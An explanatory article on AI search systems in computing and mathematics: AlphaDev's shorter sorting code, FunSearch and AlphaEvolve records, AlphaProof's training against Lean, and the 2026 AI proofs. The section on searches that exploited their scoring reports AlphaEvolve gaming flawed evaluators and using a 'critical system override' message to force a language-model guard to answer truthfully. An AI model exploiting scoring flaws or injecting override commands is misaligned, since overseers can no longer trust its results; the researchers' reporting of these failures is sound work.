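The human routine for sorting three numbers a, b and c takes three steps. It puts b and c in order, compares a with the larger of them, and then compares the smaller number from that step with the smaller of b and c. Each step takes four instructions: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. The copy preserves a number that the first conditional move might overwrite. Loading the three numbers from memory and storing them again takes six more instructions, for a total of 18.

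In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, Justine (2023) prints this code and marks the instruction that AlphaDev removed, the copy at the start of the third step. The table traces two lists through the original code, with the registers labelled R1 to R4.

| Stage | R1, R2, R3, R4 for the list 5, 9, 7 | R1, R2, R3, R4 for the list 9, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Load the numbers | 5, 9, 7, empty | 9, 7, 5, empty |
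| Step 1: order b and c | 5, 9, 9, 7 | 9, 7, 7, 5 |
| Step 2: compare a with the larger | 5, 5, 9, 7 | 9, 7, 9, 5 |
| Copy R2 into R1 (unnecessary) | 5, 5, 9, 7 | 7, 7, 9, 5 |
| Rest of step 3: compare R2 with R4 | 5, 7, 9, 7 | 5, 7, 9, 5 |

The sorted list ends up in R1, R2 and R3. For the first list, the copy changes nothing. For the second, it changes R1 from 9 to 7, but the next few instructions replace that 7 with 5.

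This works for every list. R4 holds the smaller of b and c, and R2 holds either a or the larger of b and c. If R2 is at least as large as R4, the processor overwrites R1 with R4, so R1's previous contents don't matter. If R2 is smaller than R4, R1 keeps its number. In that case R2 must hold a, because the larger of b and c cannot be less than the smaller, and R1 has held a since the start.

The argument depends on step 1. If someone skipped it and applied only the other two steps to the list 2, 3, 1, the result with the copy would be 1, 3, 2, which is in the wrong order but still has all three numbers. Without the copy, the result would be 2, 3, 2, and the 1 would be lost.

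Ullrich and Hack point out in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024) that the usual compiler methods for removing copies cannot find this saving, because it requires reasoning about which numbers are larger. AlphaDev found a similar shortcut in code for sorting eight numbers, where earlier steps also make one comparison redundant.

### Where the speed came from

DeepMind contributed routines based on AlphaDev's discoveries to the C++ library of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project. The table combines two comparisons by Mankowitz and colleagues. The instruction counts are for AlphaDev's routines and the best human ones. The times are for LLVM's new and previous library code when sorting whole numbers on an Intel processor.

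| Numbers in the list | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Time per number, old library | Time per number, new library | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 4.86 ns | 2.18 ns | 55% |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 5.43 ns | 1.96 ns | 64% |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 6.79 ns | 1.98 ns | 71% |
| 262,144 | – | – | 61.4 ns | 60.8 ns | 1% |

For five numbers, the library used a 43-instruction version that translated better into C++.

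*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), DeepMind's announcement, reported an improvement of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items. The 70% figure is for lists of five, which took about 70% less time to sort. The 1.7% figure comes from an ARM processor. On the longest lists of the same type of number, the improvement was 1% on the Intel processor, and an AMD processor showed no clear difference. Long lists of decimal numbers took 1.2% more time on the Intel processor. The gain shrinks for long lists because most of the work of sorting them happens outside these short routines.

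Most of the gain on short lists came from avoiding branches, which are points where the processor follows one of two paths depending on a comparison. Processors guess which path to take so that they can start early, and a wrong guess wastes time. LLVM's old code used branches, while the new code uses conditional moves instead. For four numbers, AlphaDev saved no instructions, yet the time fell by 57% to 75%, depending on the processor and type of number. The 18-instruction human routine also used conditional moves to avoid branches.

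Ullrich and Hack's timings for sorting three numbers separate the two effects. An ordinary routine with branches took 27.7 milliseconds to complete their test, a handwritten one that compiled to 18 instructions without branches took 6.6, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. Avoiding branches, an already known technique, could therefore provide nearly all the improvement. LLVM contributors were also applying it elsewhere in the library. In *Modify std::sort*, nilayvaish (2022) rewrote the code that divides long lists of numbers so that it avoids branches, and reported up to 50% better performance.

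AlphaDev had more freedom when it wrote routines for lists of varying length, which need branches. Shorter programs were not reliably faster for this task, so the researchers rewarded measured speed. For lists of up to four numbers, AlphaDev's code took 5% less time than a human benchmark. The benchmark used a separate routine for each length, while AlphaDev's code sorted the first three numbers and then inserted the fourth. This was a larger change than deleting a copy instruction, although LLVM's branching code for four numbers has the same outline.

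### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by exhaustive search that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. Within two months, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published a 14-instruction program that repeats part of its code in a loop and a 15-instruction program without branches. The 15-instruction program uses comparisons to look up each number's final position in a small table. Ullrich and Hack later confirmed that 17 is the minimum if a program can use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. The original claim therefore holds only for the instructions AlphaDev could use, not for the processor's full instruction set.

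Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's. In Neri's tests, AlphaDev's routine took 6% to 29% longer than it did. Neri thought somebody had very likely written the C++ version before.

*Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), from a company called mimicry, gives a 12-instruction routine for sorting four numbers that takes 43% to 69% less time than AlphaDev's, depending on the processor. The routine uses instructions that handle several numbers at once and a different method, which uses comparisons to look up the correct rearrangement of the whole list.

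Ullrich and Hack found routines like AlphaDev's without using a neural network. Their program systematically builds sequences of instructions, merges those with the same effect, and drops those that can't lead to a short enough solution.

| Time to find a routine | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDev, on specialised chips | 6 minutes | 30 minutes | about 17.5 hours |
| Ullrich and Hack, on an ordinary computer | 0.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 11 minutes |

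The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaDev. The later program did not have to find the loading and storing instructions, and its designers had tailored it to sorting after AlphaDev had shown that shorter code existed. Its fastest setting also discards unpromising sequences, so it might miss the shortest program. Ullrich and Hack used a slower, two-week search to prove that no program using the same set of instructions can sort four numbers in fewer steps than the standard human routine, which explains why AlphaDev had not found a shorter one.

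Mankowitz and colleagues had run a similar test, replacing the neural network with a search that made random changes to a program. This search failed to find the shortest routines when it started from nothing, but it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five numbers when it started from good human code. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, reported on Twitter that the language model GPT-4 had suggested removing the same copy after seeing the original code. That is one anecdote, and finding a redundant line in finished code is much easier than writing the whole routine from scratch.

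### New knowledge or fine tuning?

AlphaDev's routine for three numbers appears to have been new. Neri, as well as Ullrich and Hack, disputed how short or fast it was, but did not point to an earlier version that left out the copy. The routine was also easy to understand, unlike much of what AlphaZero learned about chess. Once people saw the shorter code, they could explain why it worked and rewrite it in a few lines of C++.

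The change was still fine tuning, since the routine makes the same three comparisons as before. The saving depends on Intel and AMD processors, whose conditional moves overwrite one of their inputs. Justine shows that ARM processors can put the result in a separate register, so they need no protective copies. Researchers had studied sorting for decades, but mostly at a more general level than individual copies on one family of processors. Few people had a reason to look for such a change by hand, since it saved only a tiny amount of time on very short lists.

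AlphaDev made larger gains on other neglected code. Its routine for unpacking a common format for stored numbers ran about three times as fast as the existing open-source version. One of its tricks was to use a single addition to both test and clear a marker. Mankowitz and Michi also report that AlphaDev made a widely used hashing function, which turns data into a short code for quick retrieval, 30% faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes. These cases make it likely that many useful improvements remain in code that experts regard as finished, at least where a machine can test the result.

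The replies to AlphaDev show how much the results of an automated search depend on what people allow it to try. The shorter sorting routines by Neri and mimicry used instructions outside AlphaDev's permitted set, so it could not have found them however long it trained.

### The code since 2023

LLVM had adopted the sorting code well before the announcement. Gelmi (2022) submitted it in January 2022 as *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, and the project accepted it that April. LLVM's more recent source code still includes it, but only to sort ordinary numbers into ascending or descending order. LLVM sorts other kinds of data with the branching routines. AlphaDev's shortcut appears in the code for three and five numbers, while the code for four is a standard sequence of five compare-and-swap steps.

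Because the library holds a C++ translation, each user's compiler chooses the instructions and may reintroduce unnecessary copies. Ashouri (2024), in *Refactor `__cond_swap` and `__partially_sorted_swap`*, proposed a small rewrite that removed one copy from the compiled code for sorting three numbers. LLVM closed the proposal that September, and its change log up to January 2025 shows no sign that it adopted the idea. The log also records a broader simplification of the sorting code in August 2024. The maintainers withdrew it because it slowed the sorting of short lists, then restored it in October because it sped up the sorting of long ones.

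The routines do not speed up every sorting program. Justine's own program sorted 255 megabytes a second with them and 275 without them. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag built them into quicksort, a common method for long lists, and made it about 1.5 times as fast on lists of 10,000 or more items that were already in order (*Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance*, 2025).

Mankowitz and Michi acknowledged in 2023 that working with individual instructions becomes harder as programs grow, and said they were trying to get AlphaDev to improve C++ code directly. DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve works on higher-level code like this.

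## Record mathematical objects found by evolving programs

While DeepMind wanted the programs that AlphaDev found, other searches use programs to produce something else, such as an unusually large set of points. Many open problems in mathematics involve finding the largest or smallest object with some property. A better object may take decades to find, but a computer can often check it almost instantly. A single valid example is enough to break a record, so a search can succeed even if it produces millions of failures.

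### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2, no three of which lie on a line. Three different points lie on a line if their sum in every coordinate is a multiple of 3. In one dimension, the only line consists of 0, 1 and 2, so the largest cap set has two points.

In two dimensions there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. There are four ways to choose three of them, and none adds up to (0,0):

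| Three points | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) | (1,1) |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) | (1,2) |
| (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,1) |
| (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | (2,2) |

A cap set can't contain five of the nine points. The nine points form three parallel rows, and a cap set can have at most two points in each, so five would have to split 2, 2 and 1. If P is the point alone in its row, the other four must lie on the three other lines through P, so at least two of them are on the same line. That line would then contain three points of the set, which a cap set doesn't allow.

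The card game Set, which Scientific American credits with inspiring many such problems, corresponds to the cap set problem in four dimensions. Each of its 81 cards has four features with three options each, and the largest collection of cards without a valid combination has 20. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In ten dimensions, according to *The Endless Exam* (2026), the largest published cap set has 2,432 points and the proven upper limit is 5,619.

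### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes and colleagues, December 2023) presented FunSearch, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve. The researchers wrote a short program that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. The result is always a cap set, so only its size matters. A language model rewrote just the function that assigns the priorities, working from two earlier versions at a time.

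The order in which the program adds points greatly affects how many it can collect. If all priorities are equal and the program takes the points in numerical order, it collects every point made only of 0s and 1s. That gives 4 points in two dimensions, which is the maximum, but only 8 of a possible 9 in three dimensions. In eight dimensions it gives 256, well below the previous record of 496, which came from a complicated combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch found a priority function that produces 512, although only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

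The researchers could read the function. It checked whether a point had the same entry in positions equally far from its two ends. From this clue, they worked out an explicit description of the 512 points and saw that it resembled the 112-point set in six dimensions.

Reading the code helped even more with the related question of how quickly the maximum grows with the number of dimensions. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the growth rate is the limit of c^(1/n) as n increases. Any cap set gives a lower bound on this limit, because combining every point of one cap set with every point of another produces a cap set in more dimensions. The 512-point set gives a bound of 512^(1/8) = 2.181, which is weaker than the 2.195 from the 112-point set. The best bounds came from admissible sets, which are lists of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones more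 efficiently.

FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors with 12 coordinates, which raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Its code treated the coordinates as four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the set and found that rotating the coordinates within any group left it unchanged, a symmetry that would have been hard to spot in a bare list of the vectors. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this symmetry. With far fewer possibilities to consider, it could handle 24 coordinates, and it found a set of 237,984 vectors that raised the bound to 2.2202.

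### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematicians Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Davis had complained that DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve report described only the 13 problems, out of more than 50, on which the system set records. The new study also covered the failures. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved it on several. The table gives some examples.

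| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most points in a 64 by 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 | Improved |
| Most spheres that can touch an equal central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | Improved |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 | Improved |
| Lowest energy of 306 electrons on a sphere | 43,862.57 | 43,862.57 | Matched |
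| Greatest minimum distance between 200 points on a sphere | 0.26099 | 0.26082 | Missed |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sum of every d-th term never goes beyond ±2 | 1,160 | 380 | Missed |

Wagner and others had used an earlier AI system to find 110 points for the grid problem. They suspected that 112 was possible, because the best known totals for grids of width 16 and 32 were 28 and 56, but months of attempts had failed. AlphaEvolve found 112 within a few days. A computer can easily check the answer by examining all 227,920 sets of three points.

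Some of the records may matter little. Davis noted that the proven upper limit for the 11-dimensional sphere problem is 868, so raising the lower limit from 592 to 593 barely narrows the range. He also thought the theoretical work behind the 592 was more likely to lead to further mathematics. AlphaEvolve's failure to find counterexamples to several famous conjectures is also hard to interpret, because there may be none.

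### From small cases to a general rule

For some problems, the researchers wanted a method that works at every size. They scored each program on many sizes at once and showed the language model its solutions to small cases, so that it could look for a pattern. One test was Problem 6 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place rectangular tiles on an n by n grid, without overlaps, so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. Five tiles, A to E, are enough for a 4 by 4 grid:

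| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | A | – | B | B |
| Row 2 | A | C | C | – |
| Row 3 | – | C | C | D |
| Row 4 | E | E | – | D |

An easy method uses 2n − 2 tiles on an n by n grid, or six when n is 4. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3, so the 2,025 by 2,025 grid in the competition needs 2,112 tiles instead of 4,048. AlphaEvolve found programs that reach the minimum for perfect squares, but the researchers scored it only on those sizes, and the programs were unreliable on others. AlphaEvolve also could not prove that fewer tiles would never be enough.

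The Olympiad answer was already known, but AlphaEvolve also found new general constructions. In one problem, points have three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic modulo a prime p, and the aim is to find a small set that contains a complete line in every direction. AlphaEvolve wrote a program for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Google's reasoning system Deep Think then proved that the set has

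p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, and another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, converted the proof into Lean. For p = 13, the set contains 697 of the 2,197 points. The improvement is small, because the best earlier formula has the same first two terms and merely leaves the rest unspecified.

In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction closely resembled one in a published paper. The researchers had not given it that paper, but the idea may have been in its language model's pretraining data.

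### Searches that exploited their own scoring

AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well, including those that exploit a mistake in the scoring. One problem was to find the fewest triangles a large network can have if it contains a given share of all possible links. Mathematicians already knew the answer, and Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it. Each program supplied 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of possible links against its share of possible triangles, joined the points with straight lines, and gave higher scores for smaller areas underneath. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the proven minimum.

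The mistake was connecting the points with straight lines. A network with half of all possible links can avoid triangles, while one with two-thirds of the links must have at least 22.2% of the possible triangles. Halfway between these points, the straight line is at 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had chosen networks that exploited such gaps between the lines and the true minimum.

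The researchers replaced the lines with a rule that never gives too low a value. Removing links never creates triangles, and adding links raises the share of triangles by at most three times the added share of links. In the example, the new rule gives 22.2% at the halfway point. That is too high, but AlphaEvolve can lower it only by supplying a better network. With this scoring, its results converged on the correct curve.

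On the first problem Georgiev and colleagues tried, the evaluator approximated areas under curves numerically. AlphaEvolve proposed highly irregular functions that made the approximations badly wrong and earned impossibly high scores. The team said they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which had worked well on similar problems.

Language models were also unreliable as part of an evaluator. In a guessing game, AlphaEvolve's programs could question a cheap language model that had been given a hidden formula and told not to reveal it. The programs found wordings that made the model reveal the formula, so the researchers limited its answers to yes or no.

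In a logic puzzle, cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth, and a perfect strategy should have won $110 every time. AlphaEvolve found such a strategy, but the strategy won only $83 on average because the models misunderstood its convoluted questions. AlphaEvolve eventually reached $110 without solving the puzzle as intended, by using a message that announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to tell the truth.

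Even an accurate score can mislead if it covers only small cases. On a problem about sums and products modulo a prime, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected growth rate for primes near a billion. The researchers concluded that the advantage would disappear for much larger primes.

### How much the experts contributed

Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours or less, and beating one published record cost a few dollars in language model fees. But they found that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when an expert in the subject used it. For the 64 by 64 grid, they told it that the best solution was probably almost symmetrical, with most of its points near the edges. For the sequence of +1s and −1s, a hint about the structure raised its result from 200 terms to 380.

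On another problem, finding difference bases, AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction called Singer difference sets. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} gives every difference from 1 to 6. Mathematicians want to minimise the square of the set's size divided by n, which is 16/6 = 2.667 in this example. The previous record was 2.6571, from a set of 128 numbers that covers every difference up to 6,166. With the Singer code, AlphaEvolve reached 2.6390.

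AlphaEvolve had found only weak constructions for a problem about sets in a plane until the researchers gave it the achievable size, but not a way to reach it. It then immediately found constructions of nearly that size, and later matched it.

AlphaEvolve also found examples suggesting that a certain inequality about polynomials might hold with smaller constants than researchers had thought necessary. The researchers realised that they had overlooked a condition requiring the polynomial's roots to add up to zero. They proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician then proved.

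Much of the success of code evolution may come from people choosing a good problem and a good way to represent its solutions before evolution starts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared simpler methods with code evolution on nine AlphaEvolve problems and found them competitive.

Mathematicians now also use AlphaEvolve for one step of a larger argument. *A Salem-Spencer-Type Construction for Large Subsets of Integer Grids* (2026) shows how to expand a finite list of points into large sets without isosceles right triangles, and AlphaEvolve supplied a list of 281 points. *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) used AlphaEvolve for computer searches but credits the ideas and proofs to its authors.

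### Records that have since fallen

At least one of AlphaEvolve's announced records was worse than an earlier published result. DeepMind's first report listed an improvement from 0.3523 to 0.3521 on a problem where lower is better, but Georgiev and colleagues cite a bound of 0.3283 published in 2019.

People and other systems have overtaken several genuine records:

| Quantity | Before the search | FunSearch or AlphaEvolve | Later result |
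|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of cap sets (higher is better) | 2.2180 | 2.2202 | 2.2292 |
| Constant for the overlap of a function with itself (lower is better) | 1.5099 | 1.5032 | 1.5029 |
| Exponent comparing sums with differences (higher is better) | 1.0598 | 1.1219 | 2, the maximum |

The cap set result comes from Lu (2026), *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. Lu's theoretical construction raised FunSearch's lower bound by about four times as much as FunSearch had raised the previous one. The upper bound is still much higher, at 2.7551. Lu also cites a recent theorem that any given cap set can be improved on in higher dimensions, so no search for a single set can reach the exact growth rate.

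*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) reports that its researchers obtained the 1.5029 without intervening in the search. The researchers behind AlphaEvolve's 1.5032 had suggested a type of optimisation method.

The exponent in the last row measures how far the number of distinct sums of a set's members can outgrow the number of distinct differences. A set usually has more differences than sums, because 5 + 2 equals 2 + 5 but 5 − 2 does not equal 2 − 5. One 17-member set has 59 sums and 55 differences, which gives an exponent of log(59/17) / log(55/17), or about 1.060. AlphaEvolve reached 1.1219, and other AI systems had raised this to 1.1449 by April 2026. In July, *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (2026) gave an explicit family of sets whose exponents approach 2, the proven maximum. The usual evaluator listed every member of a set, which limited searches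 to fairly small sets. Its scores were correct, but the searches that relied on it had found only exponents far below 2.

As with matrix multiplication, a search for examples can improve only one of the two bounds on a quantity. For a different constant involving sums and differences, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in the eighth decimal place and left the upper bound at 11/6, or about 1.8333. *A New Record for the Katz–Tao Sum–Difference Exponent* (Farnamfar, 2026) reduced the upper bound to 1.8263 with a proof that a computer system discovered.

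## Proofs of open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis

A search for examples also cannot prove that a statement holds for every one of infinitely many numbers. Experts used to check each new proof by reading it, which can take months or years and is far too slow to guide a machine's search. Lean and other proof assistants let a computer check proofs instead. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved several famous open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude.

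### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement and its proof are both pieces of code. This is a complete theorem:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line states that, for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then so is "Q and P". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", made up of a proof of P (hp) and a proof of Q (hq), and returns the two proofs in the opposite order. Lean treats a statement as a description of what would count as a proof of it, and checks that the output fits the description. If the second line ended with ⟨hp, hq⟩, Lean would reject it because it would supply a proof of P where the theorem needs a proof of Q.

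Proofs of hard theorems consist of a great many steps of the same kind, and people rarely write out every one. They use tactics, small programs that fill in a stretch of reasoning, and build on Mathlib, a shared library of theorems already proved in Lean. A part of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it. A user who has not yet proved a step can write "sorry" and carry on, as *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) explains, and Lean records which results depend on the unproved step.

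The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its author intended. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a plausible Lean version that is false. It uses natural numbers instead of positive whole numbers, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove could lead people to take a trivial proof for a great discovery.

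An expert can spot the problem in a two-line formal statement of Fermat's theorem, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, stating that theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

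Readers also have to check which theorem the code proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked the main result.

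Lean cannot check whether a theorem is important or whether someone has already proved it. It accepts a valid proof of the theorem about P and Q just as it would accept a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### AlphaProof: reinforcement learning against Lean

DeepMind's AlphaProof learns to prove theorems much as AlphaZero learned chess, with the proof checker Lean in place of the rules of the game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the "position" as the facts the proof may use and the goals it still has to reach, and each "move" as a tactic, or proof step. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a tree search explores the most promising sequences of tactics. An attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or time runs out.

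AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic it uses, which encourages short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the longest part. If a goal splits into two parts that take 3 and 5 more tactics, the score is −1 − 5 = −6. If the parts take 4 each, the score is −1 − 4 = −5, although the proof has the same total length. The scoring therefore favours splitting a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

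Every game of chess starts from the same position, but a theorem prover needs a supply of statements to work on, and people had written few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A bad translation could still be useful, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement, and Lean could check the attempt.

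Unlike AlphaZero, which started from scratch, AlphaProof first learned to predict a large body of code and mathematical text, then trained on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. After that, it learned from its own attempts in a run that used about 80,000 chip-days of computing.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept learning after it received the problem. It generated many variants, including simpler and more general versions, and trained on them in the same way. For example, if the problem were to prove an inequality for lists of any length, one variant might cover only lists of two numbers. A problem that AlphaProof always fails to solve gives it no proof to learn from, but it may be able to prove some of the variants, and the methods that work there may help with the original. The table shows the share of problems it solved in two tests.

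| Computing per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry | Putnam competition problems for undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Search for 2 chip-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search for 12 chip-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants for 50 chip-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants for 500 chip-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the variants rather than the extra computing, because even the shorter variant run used 100 times as much computing as the 12-hour search.

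At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. It took two to three days to solve each one. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a language model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Another DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and the two systems' combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

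Those competition problems were new to AlphaProof, but the people who wrote them already knew the solutions. Hubert and colleagues also point out that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research often requires new ones.

### Language models and the Erdős problems

General language models produced the 2026 proofs, rather than specialised provers like AlphaProof. They start from a much larger share of human mathematics than those provers do, including advanced theories that no competition covers. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the mathematician Tim Gowers remarked that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by people, though he did not think any human should get credit for the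 solution itself.

These models have absorbed so much of the literature, and can often search it, that they may also find an existing answer that looks new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom labelled a problem "open" on the website if he did not know of a solution, even if someone had published one. Weil deleted the announcement.

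The search was still useful, because it found answers that the problems' own cataloguer had missed. But those answers already existed, and a proof assistant would not have exposed the mistake, since a proof copied from an old paper is just as valid as a new one. An existing answer to an obscure question can be missed because few people may ever have searched the literature for it. This is much less likely for the most famous problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Generations of experts have looked for a proof of it, and they would almost certainly have noticed an earlier one.

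### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns how liquids and gases move and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a million-dollar prize. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, an internal OpenAI model solved it using millions of dollars of computing. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI had written its results out fully in Lean. Hours before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his progress with Alpöge, which built on a programme started by two other mathematicians.

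In October, OpenAI also proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread and focus. The same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two hypotheses about the limits of computing. One was the 3SUM hypothesis, that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The other was the all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis, that finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on typical inputs, followed in November.

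### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives the usual statement of the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859: apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on the critical line, the vertical line of numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2.

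The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how far the primes can stray from their expected pattern. Let Λ(n) be the natural logarithm of p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For example, Λ(8) = log 2, because 8 is a power of 2, and Λ(6) = 0. The following sum then gives each prime and prime power up to y a certain weight:

sum over n ≤ y of Λ(n) × (y/n − 1)

The sum stays close to y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π, where γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the sum is 9.114 and the formula gives 9.092. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the two can differ by only about 0.046√y, according to the formula in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide. That limit is 0.146 for y = 10, and the actual difference is 0.023. But if a zero had a real part β greater than 1/2, the difference would eventually reach sizes of roughly y^β.

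AI systems had made progress on the zeros before November. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a paper with Claude (2026) as its author. Jarred Sumner had posed the problem and guided the investigation, while Ralph Furman and Alpöge studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it. Alpöge and Furman's own preprint that month reports that more than two-thirds of the zeros are on the critical line and "simple", meaning not repeated. In an earlier landmark result, Brian Conrey proved that at least two-fifths are on the line. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the new work brought the hypothesis itself no closer to a solution. Even if most zeros are on the line, the rest could be far from it.

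OpenAI's October release addressed the other zeros. It included a "quasi-Riemann" result, which rules out zeros with a real part above some limit less than 1. Mathematicians had never proved this for any limit below 1. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists work on two versions, with limits of 11/12 and 7/8. The table shows roughly how large the difference could be at y = 10²⁴ under each result, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors.

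| | Highest possible real part of a zero | Rough limit on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2026 | Anything below 1 | Almost 10²⁴ |
| October 2026, first version | 11/12 | 10²² |
| October 2026, second version | 7/8 | 10²¹ |
| November 2026, Riemann hypothesis | 1/2 | 10¹² |

Fields Medalist Terence Tao called the quasi-Riemann result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. He predicted that people and AI working together might prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050, TechSpot reports.

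### How the proof works

Alpöge's proof has three stages. The first constructs combinations of prime sums like the one above and shows that they are at most about x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as you like. This holds for every x in certain ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as you like. The proof obtains this bound with a chain of about √x theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

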